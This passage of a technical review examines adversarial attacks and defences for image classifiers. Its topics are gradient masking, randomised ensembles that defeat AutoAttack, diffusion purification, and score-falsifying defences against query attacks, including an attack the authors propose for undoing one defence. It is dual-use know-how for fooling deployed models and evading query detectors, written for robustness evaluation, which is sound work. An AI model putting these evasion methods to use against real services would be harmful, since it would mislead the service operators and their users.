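Boytsov and colleagues froze the classifier and trained only the front end on PGD examples. They used a tiny learning rate, around 10⁻⁶, and stopped after at most one pass through the training data, whereas adversarial training normally takes dozens. The front end learned to change images very little, and the combined model was about as accurate as the classifier alone on clean images. The table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly under attack, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

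| Classifier behind the front end | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | PGD with estimated gradient | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91 | 88 | 75 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 97 | 96 | 85 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70 | 68 | 28 | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82 | 79 | 48 | 62 | 21 | 0 |

Without the front end, PGD reduced all four classifiers to about 0% accuracy. With it, 50 steps of PGD from five starting points lowered accuracy by at most 3 points. But ten steps of BPDA still fooled the model on practically every image, so the front end had added no robustness.

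The gradient-free attacks revealed this on CIFAR-10 without any knowledge of the front end. On ImageNet, the transformer with the front end kept 21% under Square Attack and 62% under the estimated gradient, compared with 18% and 60% without it. The front end made almost no difference, and the attacks look weaker on ImageNet because they did not fully succeed on the larger images. An evaluator who skipped the comparison could easily have mistaken the 62% for robustness.

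### How a small correction can ruin a gradient

Boytsov and colleagues looked for numerical faults and found none. No gradient was infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% of the values were close to zero, as in an ordinary network. This rules out both vanished gradients and the rounding to zero seen in distilled networks. They attributed the effect to gradient masking but did not work out how the front end misdirects the attack.

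A likely explanation is that the correction, like the fast waves in the Laplace random-feature classifier, is small but steep. Take a single pixel and the front end

f(x) = x − 0.002 · sin(1000x)

The function x − 0.002·sin(1000x) changes a pixel by at most 0.002, about half a brightness level. Its slope is 1 − 2·cos(1000x), which swings between −1 and 3 and is negative for a third of all pixel values. PGD moves those pixels the wrong way. Training could well produce such ripples, because it favours front ends that make PGD fail, and a network that can change only slightly can mislead the attack more easily than it can make the classifier robust. Single-step adversarial training had failed in a similar way. The gradients of the models with front ends also contained more extreme values, by one to two orders of magnitude, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

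BPDA ignores the front end's slope. Boytsov and colleagues left the front end out of the gradient calculation entirely, computing the classifier's gradient at the unprocessed image. The same method had failed against PixelDefend, which changes images far more than this front end does.

Two of the usual warning signs were also present. Accuracy under gradient-based attack stayed above zero even at a budget of 1, which allows the attack to produce any image. The attack was also stronger with the estimated gradient than with the exact one. On a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training, the exact gradient was more effective, leaving 42% accuracy compared with 53% for the estimate.

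### Why AutoAttack missed the randomised ensemble

Square Attack is the part of AutoAttack that should catch a model like this. Boytsov and colleagues defeated it by training three such models and choosing one at random for every query and every gradient computation. For three ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, they measured these accuracies in per cent:

| Ensemble | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with estimated gradient | BPDA |
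|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without front ends | 2 | 76 | 66 | Not run |
| With front ends | 89 | 74 | 64 | 3 |

The random choice stops Square Attack and the front ends stop PGD, but each hardly affects the other attack. Together they stop both, although neither makes the models harder to fool.

Square Attack fails because it compares scores from different models. Suppose the correct class leads by 2, 5 and 8 in the three models, and the attack has recorded the 2. A new square that reduces every lead by 0.1 would be worth keeping. But if the next query goes to the second or third model, the lead comes back as 4.9 or 7.9, and the attack discards the square because the lead appears to have grown. The comparison is fair only when the query goes to the first model again, which happens about a third of the time.

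When AutoAttack detects a randomised model, it prints a warning and suggests a special version. Boytsov and colleagues call the warning easy to miss. The special version averages 20 gradients at each step to cancel out the randomness, but it keeps only the two APGD attacks and drops FAB and Square Attack. Averaging removes the variation between the three models, but the result is still misleading because all three have misleading gradients.

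Boytsov and colleagues restored Square Attack and ran it after the averaged gradient attacks. They tested classifiers that had undergone adversarial training at various budgets before receiving a front end. The last column of the table shows the result of an adaptive attack, which computes adversarial examples on the classifier alone and transfers them to the full model. All attacks had a budget of 8/255, and the figures are percentages of 500 CIFAR-10 images.

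| Model, and budget in training | No attack | Gradient attacks | Square Attack added | Transfer from the bare classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, 2/255 | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| Ensemble, 2/255 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |
| Single, 8/255 | 84.8 | 82.6 | 60.8 | 43.6 |
| Ensemble, 8/255 | 84.8 | 82.2 | 80.2 | 45.2 |

Square Attack lowered the accuracy of the single model trained at 2/255 by a further 51 points, but lowered the ensemble's by less than 2. In the journal version, Boytsov and colleagues (2025) report the same main result for the ensemble, with 90.8% accuracy under full AutoAttack and 18.2% under the adaptive attack (margins of 2.5 and 3.6 points at 99% confidence). AutoAttack therefore overestimated the ensemble's accuracy under attack by at least about 73 points.

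For comparison, the best CIFAR-10 model then on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, scored 71.1%. RobustBench does not accept randomised models, so this ensemble could not have been ranked. But researchers also run AutoAttack on their own models, and Boytsov and colleagues admit that they used it on a randomised defence without realising that the attack could fail. A model can be randomised by accident, because a network left in training mode keeps switching off neurons at random.

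Their control experiment shows that randomness alone was not the cause. They built ensembles without front ends, using three different architectures so that an adversarial example for one member would not automatically fool the others. Ordinary PGD left these ensembles with about 65% accuracy, although it had left the individual members with average accuracies of only 30% to 52%. AutoAttack's randomised version brought the ensembles down to between 29% and 47%, so its averaging worked when the members had useful gradients. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* had already described the shortcomings of common PGD-based attacks on randomised ensembles and proposed an adaptive attack that overcame them.

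### Ensemble everything everywhere

Unlike the work on the front-end models, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) claimed real robustness and supported the claim with an argument independent of AutoAttack.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier receives each image at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, all stretched back to full size and stacked. Every copy gets random noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels, and small random changes of contrast and colour. The noise has a strength of 0.1, about three times the attacker's budget of 0.031. Besides the network's final answer, the defence takes predictions from its intermediate layers and combines them by a rule called CrossMax. Without adversarial training, they reported about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. With some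 adversarial training, they reported 78% and 51%, which would have beaten the best existing results by 5 and 9 points.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also showed that when an attack pushed their model towards a class, the changes to the image looked like that class, whereas attacks on an ordinary network produce changes that look like noise to a person. They hypothesised that, in general, a model whose adversarial attacks usually look interpretable to humans will also be robust.

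*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), the note that overturned the claim, describes this evidence as perhaps even more convincing than the defence's resistance to strong attacks. It seemed to rule out gradient masking because a zero gradient produces no picture and a random one produces noise. If following the gradient towards "car" draws something like a car, then the gradient must contain information about cars. It also suggests that an attacker can no longer fool the model without changing what the picture shows.

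But a gradient can contain information about a class and still miss the adversarial examples nearby. Part of the resemblance also comes from the way the input is built. If R_r is the operation that makes the copy at resolution r, and g_r is the gradient with respect to that copy, the gradient with respect to the original image is

∇ₓ L = Σ_r R_rᵀ · g_r

Each value in the 4 × 4 copy covers a block of 8 × 8 original pixels, so its gradient spreads over all 64. The sum therefore contains broad, smooth patches whatever the network has learned, and people see shapes more easily in smooth patches than in speckle.

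Recognisable adversarial changes don't show that a model is robust, because they can come from how the attack represents the change. In their own experiments, Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked ordinary pretrained classifiers and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using a sum of changes at several resolutions. The attacks produced recognisable pictures, and they present this as a way to turn such models into image generators. In the paper's introduction, they list the same kinds of model as vulnerable to adversarial examples.

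### What CrossMax does to the gradient

CrossMax works on a table of logits with one row per predictor and one column per class. It subtracts each row's largest value from that row, then each column's largest value from that column. It then takes the median of each column, or the k-th highest value when the predictors are layers of one network. This is meant to stop one badly fooled predictor from overriding the rest, as it could if the defence averaged the logits.

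Suppose three predictors all favour "dog" and place "car" 1, 3 and 2 logits behind it. After the first subtraction, the "dog" column is 0, 0, 0 and the "car" column is −1, −3, −2. The second subtraction leaves "dog" unchanged and turns "car" into 0, −2, −1. The median is 0 for "dog" and −1 for "car", so the label is "dog".

The final "car" score is (−2) − (−1), the third predictor's value minus the first's. Following its gradient raises "car" in the third predictor but lowers it in the first, which was the closest to being fooled. The second predictor doesn't affect the gradient. The "dog" score doesn't help either, because it stays at exactly 0 as long as all three predictors favour "dog". The label changes to "car" only when at least two predictors favour "car", so the attacker should raise it in the first predictor too. The gradient of a plain average of the logits would push all three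 towards "car".

The predictor that supplies the median also changes as the attack proceeds. Fort and Lakshminarayanan described this as a game of cat and mouse for the attacker and counted it as a strength. It hinders gradient descent, but their evidence did not settle whether switching predictors removes any adversarial examples. They tested CrossMax on ten separately trained networks and found 17 times the robust accuracy of ordinary averaging at a budget of 6/255, but they used only two attacks from AutoAttack, both of which follow the gradient. They also observed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, its intermediate layers still mostly identify a dog. Those attacks targeted only the final output, so the observation is weak evidence about attacks that also target the intermediate layers.

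*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* examined the model's loss surface and traced the masking to the randomness in the input and to CrossMax. With an adaptive attack, it reduced accuracy from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 but only 1% on CIFAR-100, so some robustness may remain on CIFAR-100. The drop on CIFAR-10 should be measured from 61.8%, not from the 72% in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's abstract. These results correct a bug in the first version of the note, and as with stochastic activation pruning, the defence still failed after the correction.

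### A purifier with a usable gradient

Diffusion-based purification cleans an image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in many small steps. The defence first mixes the image with random noise ε:

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε, with a between 0 and 1

It then runs the denoising steps and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise should drown out the attacker's changes, and the denoiser should return a natural-looking picture. On CIFAR-10, one version, DiffPure, takes 100 steps. Another, GDMP, runs 36 steps four times and steers each step towards the original input to keep the picture close to it.

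The DiffPure paper reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the GDMP paper reported 90.06%, though the GDMP figure came from an attack that ignored the purifier. In *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu argued that such results were inflated because attackers' gradients were wrong and evaluators judged each attack on a single random purification.

Every operation in the purifier is differentiable, but computing the full gradient takes a lot of memory because ordinary software keeps every intermediate value from all 100 network runs until the backward pass has used it. Some evaluators therefore approximated the gradient, either with BPDA or with a surrogate that takes fewer and larger denoising steps. Others used checkpointing, which stores only the image after each step and recomputes everything else when the backward pass needs it. Checkpointing should give the exact gradient,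 but Kassis and colleagues report finding problems in all the earlier implementations.

Some of these were tiny mismatches between the original run and the recomputed one. A common software library stores the time of each denoising step in a different number format from the recomputing code, so the network received slightly different times. On the one CIFAR-10 image they tested, the resulting error was as large as the gradient at DiffPure's normal setting. That is surprisingly large for a rounding difference, but one image is thin evidence of how often it occurs. In the code of DiffHammer, an earlier attack on these purifiers, they found that the backward pass used large steps while the stored images came from small ones.

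Earlier code for guided purifiers omitted part of the gradient. In GDMP, the original image affects the output both as the starting point and through the guidance at every step, but the code differentiated only through the starting point. The guidance is itself computed from a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which standard software does not keep by default.

MimicDiffusion, a later defence, starts from pure noise and uses the input only for steering, so every route from the input to the output runs through the part that the software leaves out of the gradient by default. With the gradient masked in this way, MimicDiffusion's designers reported about 92% accuracy. Kassis and colleagues changed the setting to restore the missing part, and their attack reduced accuracy to between 26% and 28%, even when the defence purified each image 128 times and took a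 majority vote.

### One purification or many?

A purifier draws new noise on each run, so the same adversarial image may fool the classifier on one run and fail on the next. Suppose an image succeeds on 10% of runs. A test with one purification usually records it as a failure, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of fooling the classifier at least once.

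Kassis and colleagues therefore used two stricter measures. For worst-case robustness, the classifier must be right on all ten purifications of an image at every step of the attack. For majority robustness, the most common label among the ten must be right. They compared several ways to compute the gradient on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The figures are percentages of 256 images, of which the classifier got 89% to 92% right without an attack.

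| Purifier | Gradient | Worst case | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 |
| DiffPure | Exact, earlier implementation | 36.91 | Not reported |
| DiffPure | Exact, corrected | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73 | 53.52 |
| GDMP | Exact, earlier implementation | 31.05 | Not reported |
| GDMP | Exact, corrected | 7.03 | 16.80 |

The worst-case figures are harsh on the defence because they allow up to a thousand random purifications over a 100-step attack, while the clean accuracy next to them comes from a single purification. The classifier sometimes gets even an unaltered image wrong, so some of the worst-case failures are probably due more to repeated purification than to the attack. The majority figures test the gradient more fairly, and by that measure the corrected version beats BPDA by 33 points on DiffPure and 37 on GDMP.

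The earlier "exact" gradient did slightly worse than BPDA against both purifiers. The comparison is rough, because the earlier study used plain PGD and Kassis and colleagues used AutoAttack, but it suggests that a faulty exact gradient can produce a weaker attack than a crude approximation implemented correctly. An evaluator who found the two about equal might reasonably have concluded that a better gradient would not strengthen the attack.

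BPDA finds changes that would fool the classifier if they got through the purifier, but many don't, because the noise covers them and the denoiser removes them. The exact gradient also accounts for how a change to the input alters the course of the denoising. Kassis and colleagues offer a theorem that an attack through the whole pipeline in effect targets the diffusion model, steering it into producing pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The diffusion model is also a trained network, so it has errors that an attack can exploit. The evidence that the attack is effective comes from the experiments, since the theorem only describes what the attack optimises.

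A closer approximation of the gradient weakens the attack much less. Under the old test with a single purification, the surrogate with fewer steps cut DiffPure's accuracy to 48.28%, and the corrected exact gradient cut it to 48.05%. With the majority vote, the exact gradient lowered accuracy by 4.3 points more than the surrogate, or 11 images out of 256. That difference is small enough to be partly due to chance, and the study gives no error bars.

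The purifiers may keep some robustness when each pixel can change by at most 8/255. DiffPure's accuracy under the corrected attack was 47.72% when it took a majority vote over 128 purifications. Kassis and colleagues then reduced the accuracy of DiffPure and GDMP to at most about 3% with a different attack, which changes neighbouring pixels smoothly and limits how different the image looks by a perceptual measure. This attack doesn't keep each pixel's change within 8/255, so the result doesn't show how robust the purifiers are under that limit.

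### Exact, approximate or no gradient?

Whether approximating a component's gradient helps an attack depends on the component. The front end hardly changes the image but has a misleading gradient, and discarding that gradient lowered the model's accuracy under attack from 88% to 0%. The diffusion purifier changes the image a great deal and its gradient is informative, so discarding it weakened the attack by more than 30 points. An evaluator can't always tell in advance which case applies, so it is safer to run the attack both with and without the approximation and report the worst case for each image.

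Gradient-free search was most useful on the single models with front ends, which return scores quickly and always give the same score for the same image. Square Attack exposed the masking in these models without any knowledge of their design. It failed when a random choice of model made the scores inconsistent, and the evaluator then needed to know that the front end could be left out. Knowledge of the particular defence also matters a lot outside image classification. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in 2025 that adaptive attacks, including random search, overcame most of the twelve language-model defences they tested.

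Computing time is a further obstacle to random search against diffusion purifiers. Ten purifications of a CIFAR-10 image take about 6.5 seconds on the graphics processor that Kassis and colleagues used. If Square Attack averaged ten purifications per query to steady the scores, 10,000 queries would take about 18 hours per image. One step of the exact gradient attack with ten purifications takes about 17 seconds, so 100 steps take less than half an hour.

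## Can a defence also stop attackers who only send queries?

If a company hosts a model and keeps its weights secret, outside attackers see only the answers to their queries. Score-based attacks need those answers to be consistent. In the randomised ensemble from the previous section, choosing one of three models at random for each query was enough to stop Square Attack. Several defences now exploit this weakness on purpose, most by falsifying the scores the service returns.

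### False scores, same label

Suppose the correct class leads its nearest rival by 4 logits, and an attacker estimates the slope for one pixel with a step of 0.01. The lead is 4.02 when the pixel is raised and 3.98 when it is lowered, so the slope is (4.02 − 3.98)/0.02 = 2. Suppose the service then multiplies all the logits by a random positive number for each query, and draws 2 for the first query and 3 for the second. The attacker receives leads of 8.04 and 11.94 and computes a slope of −195, which has the wrong sign and a magnitude nearly 100 times too large.

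The correct class still has the highest score in both answers, so the label has not changed. If the attacker sends an image on which the correct class trails by 0.5, the answer shows it trailing by 1 or 1.5, and the model still misclassifies the image. The decision boundary is where the lead is 0, and 0 times any number is 0, so the boundary does not move and every adversarial example remains.

### Answers that change with every query

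Noise is the simplest way to make answers inconsistent. Qin and colleagues (2021) proposed adding a small random change to each input, so that the service returns f(x + νu), where u holds a random normal number for each pixel and ν is 0.01 or 0.02. The boundary defence of Aithal and Li (2022) adds random noise to the logits instead. Either kind of noise can change the label of an image near the decision boundary, where the top two logits are close, so both defences lose some accuracy.

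Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, avoided this cost by multiplying the logits z by a single random factor, as in the example above:

z′ = m · z, with m drawn uniformly between a and b, both positive

After softmax, the ratio between any two probabilities becomes

p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)ᵐ

If class i is more probable than class j, this ratio is above 1. Raising it to a positive power keeps it above 1, so the order of the classes never changes.

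Scaling also disrupts random search, much as the random choice of model did. If the defence multiplies a true lead of 4 by an m of 0.6, it returns 2.4. An improved image with a true lead of 3.8 then looks worse whenever its own m is above 0.63. With m between 0.5 and 10, Square Attack rejects this improvement about 99% of the time.

Dashtbani and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with up to 10,000 queries per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Without a defence, Square Attack succeeded on every image. It succeeded on 75.5% with input noise of 0.02, and on 48.5% with a scaling factor m between 0.5 and 1,000. The same scaling reduced the success rate of NES from 99.3% to 56.9%. The noise lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.1 points, but the scaling did not lower it.

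An attacker can try to average out the randomness by repeating each query. Dashtbani and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with Square Attack, limited to 1,000 steps. Averaging ten answers per step raised the attack's success rate from 56.8% to 82.7% against input noise of 0.01, but only from 40.5% to 55.5% against scaling with m between 0.5 and 10. Scaling is harder to average out because its errors are larger. The standard deviation of m is about 52% of its mean, so the average of ten answers has an error of about 17%, or 0.7 on a lead of 4. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take about 440 repeats of every query.

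However, an attacker doesn't need to average, because m cancels in a ratio of gaps between logits. AutoAttack's second loss is such a ratio, so an attacker could run Square Attack on it and get consistent results across queries.

The ratio is preserved for any value of m if the service returns scaled logits, as Dashtbani and colleagues assume. If it returns probabilities, the attacker can take their logarithms, but a large m rounds the smaller probabilities to zero and creates a plateau like the one in defensive distillation. Their reported adaptive tests of their own defence used averaging, so its resistance to this simpler attack is unknown.

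### Answers that mislead consistently

Averaging gains nothing if the service always gives the same false answer to the same image. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, built a defence of this kind, AAA, which makes the lead appear to grow when it is shrinking. It divides the possible leads into intervals of width τ, usually 6, and reverses the trend inside each one. If L is the true lead and A the middle of its interval, the linear version returns a lead of

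L′ = 2A − L, where A = (floor(L/τ) + 1/2) · τ

For a true lead between 0 and 6, A is 3. The defence returns a lead of 5 as 1 and a lead of 4 as 2. An attacker who lowers the true lead from 5 to 4 therefore sees the returned lead rise from 1 to 2 and discards the change, even though it was an improvement.

AAA adjusts the logits in 100 small optimisation steps to bring the lead close to this target. The same steps bring the model's confidence slightly closer to its actual accuracy. The adjustment raised the time per image from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds in Chen and colleagues' test. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, a network with linear AAA kept 80.6% accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack, compared with 0.1% for the undefended network and 67.4% for an adversarially trained one. Its accuracy on clean images stayed at about 95%, compared with 87% for the adversarially trained network.

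An attacker who knows about the reversal can look for images that raise the lead. Within 100 queries, this cut the accuracy of the linear version from 81.4% to 57.3%. Chen and colleagues had a second version ready, which returns

L′ = L − 0.7τ · sin(π(1 − 2(L − A)/τ))

Between 0 and 6, this curve falls to about 0.3 as the true lead drops from 6 to 4.5, rises to 5.7 as the lead drops to 1.5, and then falls to 0. A search that goes in only one direction gets stuck, and the same reversed attack lowered accuracy only from 78.3% to 76.4%.

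Dashtbani and colleagues defeated the sine version with their Pendulum attack, which alternates between lowering the apparent lead until ten steps in a row fail and raising it until ten more fail. On a CIFAR-10 network, it increased Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. Successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average, compared with 115 for the ordinary version, so Chen and colleagues' test of 100 queries was far too short to reveal the weakness.

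### A broken line

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, used almost the same alternating attack against AAA and then designed a curve to resist it. Their defence also works in intervals of width τ = 6, but it switches rapidly between a rising line and a falling one. If B is the bottom of the interval and h = 0.3, the returned lead is one of two values:

high: L′ = B + hτ + (1 − h)(L − B)

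low: L′ = B + hτ − h(L − B)

The position of L within the interval determines which formula applies, and the choice changes every 0.12 logits. As the attacker improves an image, the returned lead jumps up and down:

| True lead | Formula | Returned lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3.06 | Low | 0.88 |
| 2.94 | High | 3.86 |
| 2.82 | Low | 0.95 |
| 2.70 | High | 3.69 |

An attacker who minimises the lead gets stuck at 0.88, because every better image in the same interval returns a higher value. Switching to maximising moves the attacker to 3.86, where they get stuck again because every better image now returns a lower value.

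Fu and colleagues tested four versions of Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images that a WideResNet-50 had classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a limit of 2,500 queries. One version accepts worse images half the time. Another uses simulated annealing, which accepts many worse images at first and fewer later. The table shows the remaining accuracy.

| Attack | No defence | Input noise, 0.02 | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line |
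|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Alternating direction | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accepting worse images half the time | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Dashed Line Defense has the highest worst-case accuracy, 60.9%, and Fu and colleagues conclude that it withstands adaptive attacks better than the other defences. But that worst case came from simulated annealing, which left 58.1% accuracy even on the undefended network. The defence added less than 3 points, so the 60.9% is mostly due to the weakness of this attack within 2,500 queries. The alternating attack is a better test because it is strong on the undefended network, and the defence did very well against it.

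The formulas suggest a stronger attack that Fu and colleagues did not try. In the interval from 0 to 6, the low formula gives values up to 1.8, and the high formula gives values from 1.8 upwards. An attacker who knows τ and h can therefore tell which formula produced a returned lead and solve for the true lead. A returned 0.88 must come from the low formula, so the true lead is (1.8 − 0.88)/0.3, or about 3.06. A returned 3.86 must come from the high formula, so the true lead is (3.86 − 1.8)/0.7, or about 2.94. The attacker can then run ordinary Square Attack on the recovered values with no extra queries, if the service returns its scores precisely enough. An attacker who doesn't know τ and h would first have to estimate them.

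Fu and colleagues rejected a version that chooses the formula at random, because an attacker could repeat a query until both values appeared. They estimated that this would take five queries on average, but with two equally likely outcomes it takes only three. An attacker needs only one query against the deterministic version.

They also prove that ordinary search almost always fails against the random version, even with unlimited queries. If each step changes the lead by less than e, the chance of success is at most

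p^⌊(τ − e)/e⌋

where p is the probability of the high formula. With τ = 6, e = 0.5 and p = 0.5, that is 1 in 2,048. In the experiment, however, ordinary Square Attack fooled the network with the random version on about 30% of images. The proof assumes that the lead starts at 6 or more and changes only in small steps, whereas Square Attack's opening stripes change almost every pixel by the full budget. The proof also says nothing about an attacker who undoes the formula.

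### Turning the apparent gradient

AAA and Dashed Line Defense change the lead in the same way for every image. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, calculate a different change for each one. Let f be the true gap between the two highest probabilities and f̃ the gap that the attacker sees. Their defence looks for false probabilities p̃ that point the apparent gradient away from the true one while staying close to the true probabilities p:

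minimise ⟨∇ₓ f, ∇ₓ f̃⟩, subject to Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̃ᵢ| ≤ 0.5

The angle brackets multiply the two gradients pixel by pixel and add the results, which gives a negative number when the gradients point in broadly opposite directions. An exact solution is impractical because the gradient of f̃ itself depends on how p̃ changes from image to image. Javeri and colleagues therefore assume that the false logits change with the image as the true ones do. This gives a target for the derivative of f̃ with respect to the logits:

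−J · Jᵀ · ∇_z f

where J is the Jacobian of the logits. An optimiser finds probabilities that match the target as well as possible within the limit. If the top class changes, the defence swaps its probability with that of the original top class, which restores the label. All this adds about 15% to the time per query. For ImageNet, the defence adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities to save computation.

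Javeri and colleagues compared several defences on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries. Dashtbani and colleagues had attacked their own ResNet-18 with the same perturbation budget but up to 10,000 queries. The table gives Square Attack's success rates from both studies.

| Defence | Accuracy lost, in points | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
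| None | 0 | 99.4% | 100% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 1.0 | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Logit noise | 0.6 | 64.1% | 66.2% |
| Random Logit Scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 47.3% | 59.9% |
| AAA, sine | 0.1 | 43.4% | 45.8% |
| Gradient Confusion | 0 | 30.7% | Not tested |

Gradient Confusion generally did best, but on a vision transformer for ImageNet, Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images with Gradient Confusion and 26.7% with AAA. Gradient Confusion also distorts the scores more. On ImageNet, its probabilities differed from the true ones by 0.58 on average, about twice as much as AAA's. That average is above the stated limit of 0.5, probably because the defence rescales and sometimes swaps the probabilities after the optimiser has finished.

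Javeri and colleagues' adaptive tests were weak. The first averaged ten answers per step, which can't help against a defence that always gives the same answer. On the vision transformer, it succeeded on 24.0% of images. The second, the Pendulum attack, exploits the shape of AAA's curve and succeeded on 30.1%. The paper reports 30.1% as the worst case, but an adaptive attacker can always run ordinary Square Attack, which had succeeded on 33.8%.

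It is also unclear why the defence works so well. On CIFAR-10, the apparent gradient differed from the true one by an average of 25° to 28° during an attack, and on ImageNet many of the angles were near 50°. A short step in a direction 50° off still gains 64% as much as one along the true gradient. NES succeeded on ImageNet with estimates that were almost perpendicular to the true gradient, although its errors were random and tended to cancel. Javeri and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong decision about a small random step is roughly the angle divided by 180°, or about 28% at 50°. Jumps in the false scores might explain some of the remaining effect. If so, an attack that takes longer steps or tolerates more bad ones could do better.

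### An attacker who ignores the scores

Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label, and scaling, AAA, Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion all aim to leave that label unchanged. Dashtbani and colleagues state that their defence is not effective against these attacks, Chen and colleagues exclude them from AAA's scope, and Fu and colleagues write that Dashed Line Defense "neither helps nor harms". Javeri and colleagues leave them out of their experiments. None of the four teams reports a decision-based attack on its own defended model.

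Chen and colleagues ran a label-only attack, RamBo, on the undefended CIFAR-10 network to show that such attacks pose little threat. With 2,500 queries and an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, RamBo left accuracy at 94.1%, while Square Attack left it at 0.3%. But at a budget of 2.5, RamBo cut accuracy to 10.4%. AAA barely changes any labels, so RamBo should cut the defended network's accuracy to about the same level. The defended network kept 63.5% accuracy under Square Attack at that budget.

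Newer label-only attacks need far fewer queries. Wang and colleagues' ADBA almost always fooled undefended ImageNet networks, averaging 198 to 686 queries. Its ℓ∞ budget was 0.05, the same as in the ImageNet tests of Random Logit Scaling, Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion. These defences don't change the network's labels, so ADBA should succeed against them equally often. The defenders' usual argument that label-only attacks need thousands of queries no longer holds when the attacker will accept any wrong class. Attackers can also get around these defences by training a substitute model on the unchanged labels.

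Adding noise to the inputs or logits might do more against label-only attacks, because it makes the label unreliable near the decision boundary, where these attacks send most of their queries. Region-based classification had a similar effect, though HopSkipJump overcame it with a coarser binary search. Dashtbani et al., Fu et al. and Javeri et al. tested noise defences only against score-based attacks, so their figures don't show how much protection noise gives against label-only ones.

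### Watching for similar queries

A service can also look for the attack in its query log. Most attacks send hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. A detector records recent queries, compares each new image with them, and blocks the account or raises an alarm when too many are similar. Unlike false scores, this can also catch label-only attacks. Fu and colleagues cite three such detectors, published between 2020 and 2025, and note that detection limits how many queries an attacker can make.

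An attacker can evade detection by spreading queries over many accounts, or by altering each image so that the detector no longer recognises it as similar to earlier ones. Another option is to use transferred adversarial examples, which may need only one query each. Attackers who adapt their queries have evaded several detectors, so detection has made query attacks harder but has not reliably stopped them.

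### Is a costlier attack a safer model?

Athalye and colleagues hold that making a model harder to attack does not make it more robust. By their standard, a model is robust if it has no adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, and returning false scores does not remove any. This standard is right if the attacker may obtain the weights, can transfer examples from another model, or has plenty of time. It is also right for comparing defences, because a result that depends on how long the attacker keeps trying will fall as attacks improve. Chen and colleagues accept that AAA does not improve robustness in this sense, and warn that it would raise a model's accuracy under AutoAttack "in an undesirable manner".

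Their case for AAA concerns deployed services. An outside attacker sees only the answers, pays for each query, and doesn't know which defence is running. Identifying the defence takes extra queries, and designing an adaptive attack takes skilled work. Dashtbani and colleagues add that a longer attack is easier to detect. On this view, a defence succeeds if it makes an attack take more money and effort than it is worth, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

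That argument holds only if the weights stay secret, examples from substitute models transfer poorly, and queries are expensive or risky for the attacker. The defence should also stay secret, because an attacker who works out how to undo it can reuse the method on every image. That secrecy is hard to count on when the teams publish their formulas and, in most cases, their code.

A defence that changes only the scores cannot make an attack cost more than the best label-only attack, so it can stop attackers only if label-only attacks are expensive too. At the $2.40 per 1,000 queries that Clarifai charged in 2018, Square Attack's average of 73 queries on an undefended ResNet-50 would cost about 18 cents per image, and ADBA's averages would cost between 48 cents and $1.65. False scores could therefore add at most about $1.50 to the average cost of fooling one of these networks. They could add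 much more when the attacker needs a particular wrong class, for which HopSkipJump used up to 25,000 queries, or $60 per image.

A service that returned only labels would block score-based attacks completely, without falsifying any scores. Chen and colleagues object that users need to know how confident a model is. A fair test of these defences is therefore how useful their scores remain. On CIFAR-10, Dashtbani and colleagues measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 2.7% without a defence, 2.2% with AAA, and 4.0% with random scaling between 0.5 and 10. Random scaling also returns different confidence values when a user submits the same image twice.

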